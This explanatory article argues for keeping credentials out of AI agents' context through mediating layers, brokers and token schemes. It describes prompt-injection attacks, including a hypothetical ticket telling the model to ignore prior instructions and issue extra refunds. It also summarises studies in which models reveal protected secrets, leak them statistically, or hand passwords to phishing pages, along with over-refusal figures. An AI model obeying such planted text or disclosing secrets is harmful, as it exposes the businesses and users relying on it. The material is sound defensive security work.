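# Keeping credentials away from AI agents with a layer between the model and its tools

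## Agents, tools and credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order, send an email or change a file, it needs tools, which are pieces of software that another program runs when the model's output calls for them. An AI agent is the model together with this program, which also feeds the results back to the model. Most tools that reach a company's systems need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a service that a request is authorised.

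Whoever builds an agent has to decide where to store the credentials and which parts of the system can read them. The simplest set-ups keep them in files next to the agent, or even in the text that the model reads. Other designs put a separate component, the mediating layer, between the agent and its tools. This layer holds the credentials, checks each request and filters what the tools return. Companies sell such components as gateways, brokers or proxies.

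### A tool call, step by step

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle customer complaints. The agent has three tools: `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `get_order` looks up an order, and `refund` sends money back through an outside payments service. The payments service accepts a refund request only if it includes the shop's secret key. In the open ticket, a customer says that order 4417, worth $60, never arrived. This is an ordinary use of tools, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among its first examples.

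At the start, the program sends the model the shop's instructions, the request to deal with the ticket, and a description of each tool with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. All of this is part of the context, meaning all the text the model has to work from at a given step: instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. The model calls `read_ticket` and `get_order`, and then produces something like this:

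```
{"id": "call_3", "name": "refund",
 "input": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 60}}
```

The three fields, which follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, are an identifier that later matches the result to the call, the name of the tool, and an object with the arguments. No money has moved yet, because the call is only structured text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own."

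The program around the model now reads the call, finds the code for `refund` and runs it. That code sends an ordinary web request to the payments service, roughly as follows:

```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer (the shop's secret key)

{"order": "4417", "amount": 60}
```

The key first appears here, where the code for `refund` adds it. The model's output did not contain the key, and the model could write a valid call without having read it.

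The payments service checks the key, makes the refund and returns an answer, such as a refund number and a status. The program adds this answer to the context and sends everything to the model again. The model may write a reply to the customer or produce another tool call, in which case the program repeats these steps. Anthropic describes a loop that continues as long as the model's response stops at a tool call, and OpenAI describes the same steps for its own models.

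The model thus receives only a tool's description and its result, never the code in between. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already has. For example, if the program has the order number from an earlier step, the tool can be `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and the program supplies the number. The program can supply a secret key in the same way, so the model doesn't need to write it.

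### Which part can read what

The safety of a secret depends on which part of the system can read it, so it helps to distinguish four parts that people loosely group under the word "agent": the model, the program around it, the code they launch, and the outside service.

The model reads only the context. If the key is in the context, the model can repeat it in a reply or copy it into the arguments of a tool call. In many deployments the model runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so everything in the context also leaves the shop's machines.

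The program around the model usually runs on a machine that the shop controls. It assembles the context, carries out the tool calls, and can open any file its user account can open. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer's program receives only the results.

The code an agent launches is easy to overlook. The shop's three tools are fixed functions that a developer wrote and presumably read through. Many agents, however, also have a tool that runs shell commands, which lets the model write new code and have it run immediately. Others load add-ons from strangers. Such code normally has no access to the conversation. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools, points out that a tool typically receives the user's prompt only if the agent passes it as an argument. But the code does inherit the agent's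 access to the file system, including any credentials stored there.

The model can read only its context. Code that the agent runs can read files but not the context, and tool results carry that code's output into the context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines "skills", add-ons that bundle written instructions with scripts, and describes how agent frameworks capture whatever a script prints and put it in the context. On such a framework, a key that a developer prints while debugging a script also reaches the model.

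The payments service receives the request and the credential, but not the conversation that led to them. If the credential is valid, the service cannot distinguish a refund the customer deserved from one the model requested by mistake or one a thief typed in.

### Credentials, scopes and expiry

For agent skills, Chen and colleagues classify credentials into nine types, including API keys (strings that identify a paying customer to an online service), database passwords, private encryption keys, session cookies and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

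Many of these are bearer tokens in practice. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a technical standard for such tokens on the web, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove possession of a separate cryptographic key. The shop's payments key is a bearer token, so a stranger with a copy can use it just as the shop can.

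Limits on a token make it less dangerous to lose. One is its scope, which restricts what the token permits. The companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), describes an older practice in which people gave their passwords to outside applications. An application with the password had far more access than it needed, with no time limit, and the owner could not shut out one application without shutting out all of them. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service uses its own token to get a customer's photos from another website and never learns her password. Similarly, a payments token with a refund scope could refund order 4417 but not change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Jones and Hardt also recommend that each token specify the service for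 which it is valid, so that other services refuse it.

An expiry time limits how long a token works. The sample token in Jones and Hardt lasts 3,600 seconds, and they recommend lifetimes of an hour or less, especially for software that runs where leaks are likely. A program that needs longer access can hold a refresh token, which it sends only to the server that issues tokens, to get a new access token. The refresh token must also be kept secret, and it lasts longer than the access token.

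Neither an expiry time nor a narrow scope stops a credential from leaking. A thief with a one-hour token has up to an hour to use it, and a refund takes about a second. If the token is limited to refunds, the thief can still send refunds to the wrong people. Many ordinary API keys have no expiry date and work until somebody notices and revokes them.

### Where the keys sit today

The crudest place for a key is the prompt. Once a developer writes it into the agent's instructions or a user pastes it into the conversation, it is in the context. A tool's source code is not much better. In a sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, Chen and colleagues found 107 that exposed credentials because their developers had carelessly left them in the skill. Even after developers removed secrets from the original repositories, the secrets survived in more than 50 independent copies.

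More careful developers use environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. These values are often still stored in a text file called `.env` in the program's folder, which Hu and colleagues describe as a common place to keep an agent's credentials. Other software stores credentials in its own configuration files, such as `.aws/credentials` for Amazon's cloud.

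The Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts a server between an agent and a service's tools. The agent's program acts as the client and sends tool calls to that server. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP as an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and tools, so that developers need not build a new connector for every source. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. This figure doesn't count people or companies, but it suggests that a great many tool calls now go through MCP.

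According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, an MCP server can run locally on the user's machine or remotely on the provider's platform. Where the key goes depends on where the server runs. The protocol's rules make authorization optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers that communicate over the web should follow the protocol's authorization procedure if they support authorization, while local servers should take their credentials from the environment. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, reports that the July 2026 revision has kept this arrangement for local servers.

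The user usually has to paste a key into a settings file. *Usage with Claude Desktop*, a guide from the workflow automation company Make, is typical. The user needs an API key with two scopes, one to read workflows and one to run them, and enters it in Claude Desktop's configuration file, under the settings for Make's local server. The scopes are sensibly narrow, but the key is stored in plain text on the user's computer.

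In all these places except the prompt, the model reads the key only if a tool result carries it into the context, but code on the same machine can usually read it at any time. Security researchers call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning that a program can automatically use every permission of its host. Suppose the shop installs an add-on that turns order records into printable receipts. The add-on doesn't need the payments key, but if it runs under the same user account as the agent, it can open the `.env` file and read the key without anyone having decided to allow it. Chen and colleagues use the term for this situation, in which an installed skill gets all the privileges of the process that runs it, without separate permission for each credential.

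### Prompt injection

An attacker can get a secret through launched code or through the model. Going through the model doesn't require access to the shop's machines.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them. This is possible because the shop's instructions and a customer's message both reach the model as text in the same context, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. The ticket about order 4417 might end with an instruction to ignore all previous ones and refund ten other orders as well. A human clerk would ignore it, but a model might produce the ten tool calls, and the program would run them, each with a valid key. If the agent also had a tool for opening files, the attacker could use the ticket to request the contents of `.env` in the reply to the customer.

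Malicious instructions can reach an agent through its tools as well as through tickets, web pages and emails. Hu and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions in a tool's description so that the model picks the malicious tool over the legitimate ones the user has installed. Some software scans descriptions for suspicious wording, but Hu and colleagues note that it often fails against attackers who change their wording to evade it.

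### The mediating layer

With a mediating layer, the shop moves the payments key from the agent's machine to a component outside the agent that runs with its own permissions. The agent's tool calls and their results must pass through this component.

The layer's first function is to supply the credential. For example, the agent sends a request with no key in it to refund $60 on order 4417, and the layer adds the key after the request leaves the agent.

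Before it does so, the layer checks whether this agent may issue refunds at all, whether order 4417 belongs to the open ticket, and whether $60 is no more than the customer paid. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes the first of these checks easier, because requests over the web must now name the tool in a header, a labelled line at the top. According to the Model Context Protocol project, gateways can therefore authorise a call using that line alone. But the order number and the amount are arguments, which are sent in the body of the request, so a layer that enforces a refund limit still has to read the body.

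Finally, the layer filters the result. The payments service might return the customer's card details along with the refund number, or an error message that repeats the key. The layer removes or replaces such values before the result reaches the agent, so the model reads only that the refund of $60 on order 4417 went through.

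## Why the model should not see credentials

There are four reasons to keep credentials out of the model's context. Software copies whatever enters the context to places such as logs, memory files, generated code and the records of the company that runs the model. Nobody can rely on a model to withhold a secret it has read. A leaked bearer token works outside the session it leaked from. The model can also do its task without seeing the token.

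The premises don't all depend on one another. For example, copies of the key would end up in the logs even if there were no attacker or the model resisted every trick.

### Copies of the context

Suppose the shop's developer writes the payments key into the agent's instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes what can follow. Once the secret is in a prompt, a message or a tool's configuration, copies of it end up in the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Later, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake by the model leads to disclosure or misuse. The key then authorises whatever its permissions cover, and if it is long-lived, a thief can keep using it elsewhere.

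Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, a company with its own vault for agents' credentials, and the chain is reasoning rather than measurement. Still, the copying is easy to trace in the shop. At every step, the program sends the whole context, including the key, to the model provider's servers. If the program saves conversations so that staff can review complaints, the saved file contains the key. If the shop asks the agent for a script that tallies the week's refunds, the model may write the key into the script. Engineers built these systems to keep text and make it easy to find, which makes them unsuitable for secrets.

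The provider's copy might also end up in training data. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) warns that platforms may collect prompts and records of agents' runs without permission and later train models on them. A model could then memorise a key, particularly one that recurs or appears beside distinctive text such as the name of the service. The paper's example is one user's allegation that a coding tool, ZCode, uploaded whole project folders, including histories that could still hold deleted credentials. One allegation is thin evidence that the practice is widespread, but the shop can't easily find out what happened to its own key.

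Agents that message each other create more copies of credentials. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaked 1.5 million API tokens in 2026, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a vendor's paper that repeats the figure from another source. The tokens included OpenAI keys that agents had shared with each other in plain text.

Researchers have better numbers for the opposite direction, from tools into the context. Chen and colleagues drew their 17,022 skills at random from the 170,226 on one marketplace, SkillsMP. They searched the skills' text and code and narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with an agent in an isolated container that held fake credentials, each with a unique marker for tracing. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times on material with a planted instruction. Three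 reviewers then read the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed leaks, with 1,708 separate issues. Eighty-three of these skills were malicious. The other 437 leaked through developers' carelessness and accounted for 1,371 of the issues. Of those, 73.5% were information exposure, mostly through debugging lines that developers had used to inspect a value and then forgotten to remove. Such a line does little harm on the developer's own screen, but once the printed text is in an agent's context, anyone who can talk to the agent can ask for it.

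The 73.5% is a share of the careless issues only, and equals 59% of all 1,708 issues. Chen and colleagues also write that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal runs. This is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which 237 skills mostly behaved well until they processed a planted instruction. A substantial part of the leakage therefore seems to require an attacker. The 3.1% comes from a single marketplace, and the rate may differ in other collections of skills.

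MCP servers have a similar problem with logs. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 10,655 servers from GitHub and public registries. They searched the source code, without running it, for paths by which a sensitive value could reach a log, an outgoing request or a tool result. They found a leakage risk in 1,317 servers (12.4%), and confirmed it in 192 of the 200 they checked by hand.

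Most of that 12.4% has nothing to do with the model. In 1,110 servers the code wrote passwords, tokens or similar secrets to a log or the screen in plain text, and in 628 it did the same with personal data such as email addresses. (A server can be counted in more than one category.) Only 43 had a path from a sensitive variable to an outgoing request or a tool result, and 10 had one from a sensitive file. Yan and colleagues also count it as a leak when a server puts its search key in the header of a request to an outside service, which is how such keys work. The study is good evidence that programs which handle keys tend to log them, but it gives little idea of how often a key reaches a model.

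None of these studies measured how many copies a key leaves once it is in the context. The premise that it leaves copies rests mainly on how agent programs work, and a developer can check it for a particular system by searching the logs.

### Whether a model can keep a secret

Developers who put a key in the prompt often add a rule that the model must never reveal it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested such a rule on 363 models. They put a random 16-character string in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context), along with an order to protect it from everyone. A second AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the string. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The researchers discarded the other 17, most of which they could not test with text.

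These numbers overstate the danger in some ways. The prompt did not present the string as a password or key, and a model might be less likely to reveal something it recognises as valuable. The 363 models were the catalogue of one reseller, OpenRouter, which includes cheap models, old models and some tuned for role play, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also revealed the string. Counting a model as failing after one successful attempt is appropriate for the shop, because a thief needs to get the payments key only once. The 50 models that never revealed the string might still do so under attacks that Serpa and colleagues did not try.

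The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep API keys and database passwords out of it. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a post from Auth0, a company that sells login software, explains that a model doesn't always follow instructions, so it may disclose a secret even when told not to.

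Auth0 also discusses another popular precaution, the ignore file. Several coding agents let users list files that the agent should not read, and many users list `.env`. This is useful because it stops the agent from opening the file on its own while exploring a project, but it doesn't affect what the developer's own code puts into the prompt. It also wouldn't prevent the leaks that Chen and colleagues found most often, in which a script had legitimate access to the credential and printed it.

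A model can leak a secret through its other answers even when it refuses to reveal it directly. This weakens a more serious objection, that models are improving and will learn discretion. The objection has some merit, since many recent models do refuse direct requests for secrets. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a number to protect, and the models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as lists of numbers, and trained a small second model to guess the secret from the answers. From Claude Opus 4.6's answers, this second model guessed 82% of four-digit secrets exactly, where blind guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries.

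The likely explanation is that a model told to protect a number also avoids it in unrelated answers, which leaves a statistical trace. More emphatic instructions can make the trace clearer. Guesses at the number Opus 4.6 was protecting were no better than chance under a one-line instruction, but got 64% of the digits right under a long and insistent policy. The more capable models tended to leak more, and two of the eight tested, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or above.

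A payments key is much longer than four digits, and Fairoze and colleagues found that longer secrets are harder to recover. With eight-digit secrets, the attack recovered at best 41% of the individual digits. The attacker must also know the secret's length and be able to practise freely on the same model. On this evidence, the shop's key is probably safe from this method. However, the experiment is evidence that a model can leak a secret even when it refuses to state it.

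Fairoze and colleagues also attacked a personal-assistant agent whose files contained a nine-digit social security number. The agent never revealed the number when they asked for it directly. With planted instructions, they recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials on Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Passwords on the wrong website

An attacker may be able to get a secret without asking for it. In phishing, a fake message leads to a fake login page, where the victim enters a password during an ordinary task. An agent that holds passwords can make the same mistake without breaking any rule about secrecy, because logging in is part of its job.

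*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents give credentials to phishing pages. The researchers invented 15 services, from banking to health care, and gave agents made-up account details along with tools for opening pages and submitting forms. Each fake page carried one of eight clues, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address or a certificate warning. Every phishing case was paired with a legitimate one that had the same service and style of request but used the real address. The researchers counted a leak only if the fake page received actual values from the agent's records, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

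In one setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In another, the user only asked the agent to sort an inbox that contained either one phishing message or its genuine counterpart. The table gives the results in percent. A "refusal" is a genuine case in which the agent submitted nothing.

| Model | Leaks, user asks for login | Refusals, user asks for login | Leaks, inbox | Refusals, inbox |
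|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

All seven models leaked in both settings. They leaked less when sorting the inbox, but mostly because they acted less often overall. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its refusals of genuine tasks rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, since the user had never asked the agent to log in anywhere. But leaks and completed logins also fell together when the user did ask for a login and worded the request cautiously. GPT-5-mini then leaked in 9.4% of phishing cases instead of 59.9%, but left 46.9% of genuine logins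 undone, up from none. In a third setting, the phishing message referred to a real bill or account problem, which the agent could solve by ignoring the link and going to the true site. GPT-5-mini did best, solving the problem this way in 27.7% of cases, and Opus 4.8 never did.

For some models, much of the leakage came from cases where the clue was plain HTTP on a page with the correct hostname. Plain HTTP is unencrypted, so others on the network can read what the agent sends. When the user had asked for a login, every model submitted the details in 81% to 94% of these cases. Without these cases, the leak rate falls from 19.9% to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 31.2% to about 23% for Opus 4.8, but stays near 76% for Llama. Sending an unencrypted password to the right site is a real exposure, but a thief has to be in a position to intercept it, so it's a lesser failure than typing the password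 into the thief's own page.

Some runs gave the agent the official domain and told it to compare this with the site's domain before logging in. When the user asked for a login, this reduced GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% and its refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. The instruction did not mention encryption, so an agent could follow it exactly and still send the password over plain HTTP.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a "vault policy", a paragraph in the system prompt that told the agent to release account details only on the official domain. No software enforced it, and the agent still held every password. For Gemini 3.6 Flash in the inbox setting, the policy cut leaks from 16.7% to 6.2% but raised refusals from 31.2% to 87.5%. For GPT-5.6-luna, leaks and refusals both fell. These results don't measure the effect of a vault that withholds the password itself. However, the benchmark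 defines a legitimate destination as the exact hostname over a valid encrypted connection, and ordinary software can check that every time without judging whether a page looks right.

The benchmark did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, or Gemini 4. The best current agents may well do better than the models tested, since the stronger of those leaked less than the weaker ones. But a low leak rate only delays the loss of a secret that a single disclosure compromises, because an attacker can send the shop as many messages as he likes. If one message in a hundred succeeds, he can expect to have the password within a few hundred.

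### What a thief can do with a copy

A customer who tricks the shop's agent into issuing false refunds can use only the agent's three tools, and only while it is running, and the shop can keep a record of every call. A thief who has the payments key can bypass the agent. The payments service accepts the key from anyone, so he can send requests from his own computer at any time and do everything the key permits, which may include more than refunds.

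In the last step of the chain Kenney and colleagues describe, a thief can replay a long-lived bearer token outside the agent, the session and the company's own controls, so any refund limit the shop built into its agent no longer applies. Deleting the conversation does not revoke the token, and it can take a long time before anyone does. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research on public GitHub repositories, which found that many exposed secrets remained valid long after developers had published them.

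The premise applies specifically to bearer tokens. If a service also requires proof of a separate cryptographic key, a copied token is of little use by itself. But the thief may then look for that key, so the same argument applies to keeping the key out of the model's context.

Short-lived tokens make exposure less harmful, and developers who can use them should, but some developers are wrong to call exposure harmless with them. Even an hour is ample time to issue false refunds. A leak may also include a refresh token, as with a Google Workspace skill described by Chen and colleagues. It printed the access token and the refresh token together, so anyone who read the output could try to obtain new access tokens after the first expired. Short-lived tokens are also an option only where the service issues them. API keys were the most common credentials that Chen and colleagues found written into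 skills, at 29.7%, and many of those never expire.

### The task without the key

The model usually doesn't need the key to do its work, so the shop doesn't have to weigh these risks against the value of the agent. Auth0 describes a developer whose tool sends notifications to customers' phones. The tool's description lists the service's key as a required argument. The model has to fill in every required argument, so the developer also puts the key in the system prompt. The fix is to remove the argument from the description and the key from the prompt. The code behind the tool then fetches the key when it runs, and the model supplies only the device and the message.

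The shop's refund tool already works this way. The model works out that order 4417 never arrived and that the customer paid $60. The key is the same in every call, so seeing it would not help the model decide whether a refund is due. Kenney and colleagues showed that code containing no GitHub key could make an authenticated request to the live GitHub service through Corvic's vault.

Browser logins are a harder case. The agents in CredLeakBench had to submit a username and password themselves, so the values passed through the model. The model could instead name the account and let a program fill in the password. A few tasks concern the value itself, such as finding out why a key doesn't work. The model may then need to know that the key is too short or has the wrong prefix, and a program can report that without revealing the rest of the key.

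Giving an agent its own account is a good idea. The company can then give it fewer permissions, see in the records which actions were the agent's, and close the account without locking out the staff. Kenney and colleagues similarly advise separate identities for reading and writing and warn against shared administrator tokens. But a separate account doesn't prevent the model from reading the password. People who run companies sometimes object that they hand passwords to contractors all the time and could do the same with an agent. A human contractor has to know the password because he types it in, whereas the agent's requests already pass through a program that can add the password.

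Comparing the agent to a contractor also makes it look more trustworthy than it is. A contractor who receives a letter from a stranger asking for the shop's password will normally recognise the fraud, and he could lose his contract and reputation if he complied. An attacker who finds wording that works on a model can reuse it in every session that runs the same model.

Auth0's fix takes the key out of the prompt but leaves it on the agent's machine. Auth0 writes that secrets can safely sit there, and that even the agent's own process can read them, as long as they stay out of the context. The leaks in agent skills suggest that this condition is hard to meet. The Google Workspace skill handled its tokens in code, as Auth0 advises, and then printed them. An agent with a shell tool can also run a command that lists its environment variables, and the output goes into the context.

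## What it means for an agent to hold no credential

Companies that sell mediating layers like to claim that the agent never holds a credential. Sometimes this means that the agent's machine contains no key at all, and sometimes only that the model doesn't see the key or that the key expires quickly. Four questions about a password, key or token help to tell these cases apart:

- Can the model read the value?
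- Can code that the agent launches read it?
- Does it work away from the approved path, for example from a stranger's computer?
- How long does it work?

Strictly speaking, an agent holds no credential if neither the model nor the code it launches can read a value that works outside the approved path. For the shop's refunds, that path runs from the agent through the mediating layer to the payments service. Even a one-minute token counts as a credential, because the fourth question affects only how much harm a leak can do.

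The table applies the questions to six arrangements, for an agent that can run shell commands.

| Arrangement | Can the model read it? | Can launched code read it? | Does it work off the approved path? | How long does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the prompt | Yes | If the model passes it on | Yes | Until someone revokes it |
| Key in an environment variable | If a tool result contains it | Yes | Yes | Until someone revokes it |
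| Secret injected into an approved process at run time | If a tool result contains it | The approved process can, and sometimes others | Yes | Until someone revokes it |
| Placeholder | Often, but it is worthless | Yes, but it is worthless | No, if the layer checks the destination | As long as the layer accepts it |
| Session token for the mediating layer | If a tool result contains it | Usually | Only at the layer | Usually one session |
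| Short-lived token | If a tool result contains it | Usually | Yes, unless it requires a private key | Seconds to an hour |

With run-time injection, the process may have access to the secret for only a few seconds, but the secret stays valid after that. If the process copies the shop's payments key during those seconds, the copy will still work next month. Only the placeholder meets the strict definition, and only if the layer restricts where it sends the real value.

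A weaker rule has more support among people who write standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to have credentials, preferably short-lived ones, but forbids the language model any access to them. An agent can meet both requirements because "agent" here means the whole program, of which the model is one part. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has since adopted it as the starting point for its own draft.

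Yaron Sheffer had asked for the ban in a June 2026 review, because the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. In a reply on the group's mailing list, Bu (2026) suggested going further by putting keys and signing behind a separate component that can refuse the model's requests. This separation matters for agents with a shell tool, because the model can reach any credential that the code it launches can reach.

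### The three models of CB4A

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes three ways for an agent to use a service when a separate broker holds the real credential.

In the proxy model, the broker works like the shop's mediating layer. It checks the agent's session token, adds the real credential to the request and passes back the response. This works with any service, including the shop's payments service, which accepts only its one secret key. But every call takes two network hops, the broker has to understand every service's format, and all calls stop if the broker fails.

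In the minting model, the broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a temporary token with a narrow scope. It gives this token to the agent, which calls the service directly. The token lasts seconds or minutes. Hartman's sample request is for 60 seconds of permission to post in one Slack channel. The large cloud providers already issue tokens of this kind, and GitHub issues temporary tokens for particular repositories.

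In the wrapping model, the broker hands over the long-lived key itself and schedules its revocation for the end of the task. If the revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely. Hartman advises against this model except for old services that offer no alternative.

Hartman recommends minting as the main model for mostly practical reasons, even though the agent then has a real credential in its memory. The broker issues tokens but doesn't handle the traffic that follows, so it doesn't slow down every call or become a bottleneck. Cloud providers have shown that the method works at very large scale, and a leak does limited damage because the token soon expires.

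Minting has less of an advantage over a proxy during outages than Hartman claims. He lists only the proxy as a single point of failure, but he also requires the broker to issue nothing when the parts that decide on requests or mint tokens are down. Agents with 60-second tokens would therefore stop working about a minute after such an outage began. Hartman also writes in his overview that the agent never holds real credentials, but in his comparison of the models he writes that it holds one temporarily under minting.

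The larger drawback of minting is that the agent's calls bypass the broker, so a broker that only mints tokens is not a full mediating layer. The shop's broker could approve a refund on order 4417 and issue a token for it, but the agent could use that token for a different refund unless the payments service offers tokens limited to one order and one amount. The response would also go straight to the agent, so the broker could not remove card details from it.

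agentgateway (2026), a project that develops a gateway for agents, prefers to give the agent no credential at all. Its argument is that other measures reduce the damage from a leak, whereas this one removes the thing that leaks. The project has an obvious interest in proxies, but by the four questions it is right that a proxy keeps more from the agent. Whether that justifies the extra hop depends on the work. The shop's agent might issue a refund every few minutes, which puts no strain on a proxy, while an agent that reads millions of files from cloud storage could well overload one.

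Hartman's draft has probably lapsed. Internet-Drafts last six months at most, and this one was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In late August the IETF's public tracker still listed only the original version of 29 March, and there is no sign of a second one. The draft was an individual proposal without a working group's backing, so CB4A is not a standard, though the three models remain a useful classification.

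### Token exchange

One way to mint a token is token exchange, a standard extension of OAuth. A program sends a token it already has to the server that issues tokens and requests a new one for a particular service and scope. If the server's rules allow it, the server returns the new token, typically with fewer permissions and a shorter life.

Exchanging tokens is especially useful when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that only traces parcels. The support agent can exchange its token for one that permits reading courier records and pass that on, so the parcel agent never has a token that can issue refunds. Keycard, a company that manages identities for agents, sells a product that narrows access in this way at each handover, according to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*. Kasselman and colleagues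 also recommend that a tool exchange the agent's token for a new one before calling a backend service, and warn against forwarding the original.

Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, describes a flaw in long chains of token exchanges, reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. An exchange can combine one token for the user with another for the agent acting on the user's behalf. A compromised program in the middle of the chain can submit two tokens from unrelated tasks and receive a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place. Sweeney proposes that at each handover the server sign a receipt naming both agents and both tokens.

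### Binding a token to a private key

A minted token with a narrow scope and a short life is normally still a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) changes this. In Hartman's version, the agent generates a new key pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the broker, which binds the token to it. With each call, the agent sends the token and a short proof signed with the private key, and the service checks both. Someone who finds the token in a log or in the model's context can't use it because they can't produce the proof.

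Hartman concedes that the protection fails if a thief takes both the token and the private key. Both usually sit in the same program's memory. DPoP therefore gives strong protection against leaks through prompts and logs, but little against malicious code on the agent's machine. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in separate security hardware, which makes them much harder to copy. Even then, malicious code on the machine might be able to use the hardware to sign its own requests.

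DPoP also does not help when an attacker has tricked the agent. The proof covers a request's method and web address but not the order number or the amount, and a tricked agent would sign a false refund just as it signs a genuine one.

The service also has to support DPoP. Where it doesn't, Hartman routes the call through the broker's proxy, which checks the proof and then adds the real credential. An organisation that followed this rule strictly would need the proxy for every service without DPoP, so the proxy might carry much of the traffic even though Hartman presents it as a fallback. But he leaves DPoP out of the minimum version of CB4A, in which the agent gets a short-lived bearer token.

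### The July 2026 delegation draft

In Sweeney's design, an agent's calls normally go through a proxy. A user stores credentials with a delegation server, which issues the agent a delegation token. The token lists the permitted operations and resources, such as reading the files in one Google Drive folder with no more than ten calls. It contains a reference to the stored credential but not the credential itself. Each use of the token requires a DPoP proof. Sweeney recommends that tokens expire after 15 minutes and allows at most an hour. The agent presents the token to the delegation server, which makes the call and returns only the service's response.

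This arrangement makes it easier to withdraw access. Hartman admits that a minted token may keep working for a while after it is revoked, because some services store earlier decisions to accept it. Sweeney's server makes every call itself, so it can refuse a revoked token without waiting for other services. He requires it to refuse the revoked token within one second and any tokens derived from it within five.

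The delegation token is a credential, and so is the session token in Hartman's proxy model, so Sweeney overstates the case in concluding that a compromised agent has nothing worth stealing. Some proof of this kind is hard to avoid, since the layer has to identify the calling agent before it can decide what to allow. But these tokens are less useful to a thief than the credentials the layer keeps. If a thief took the shop agent's session token, the payments service would reject it. The thief could still use it to request refunds through the mediating layer until it expired, but only within the layer's limits, and only if the layer accepted connections from the thief's computer.

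The two designs may also converge. Sweeney plans for services that support his protocol to accept a scoped token directly from the agent, which would amount to minting. His draft expires in January 2027 and was still an individual proposal in early September.

### 1Password and Codex

In May 2026 the password manager 1Password announced an integration with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can list the names of stored secrets and add new ones through an MCP server on the developer's computer. According to 1Password, the server can't return the secrets' values. Biometric Update describes a demonstration in which Codex built an online bookshop that takes payments through Stripe. Codex put placeholders in the code, and the real Stripe key was added to 1Password outside Codex.

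The bookshop still needs the real key when it runs, and reads it from what looks like an ordinary `.env` file. 1Password supplies the file's contents on demand and doesn't write them to disk. *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) distinguishes letting a workflow use a credential from giving the agent the credential.

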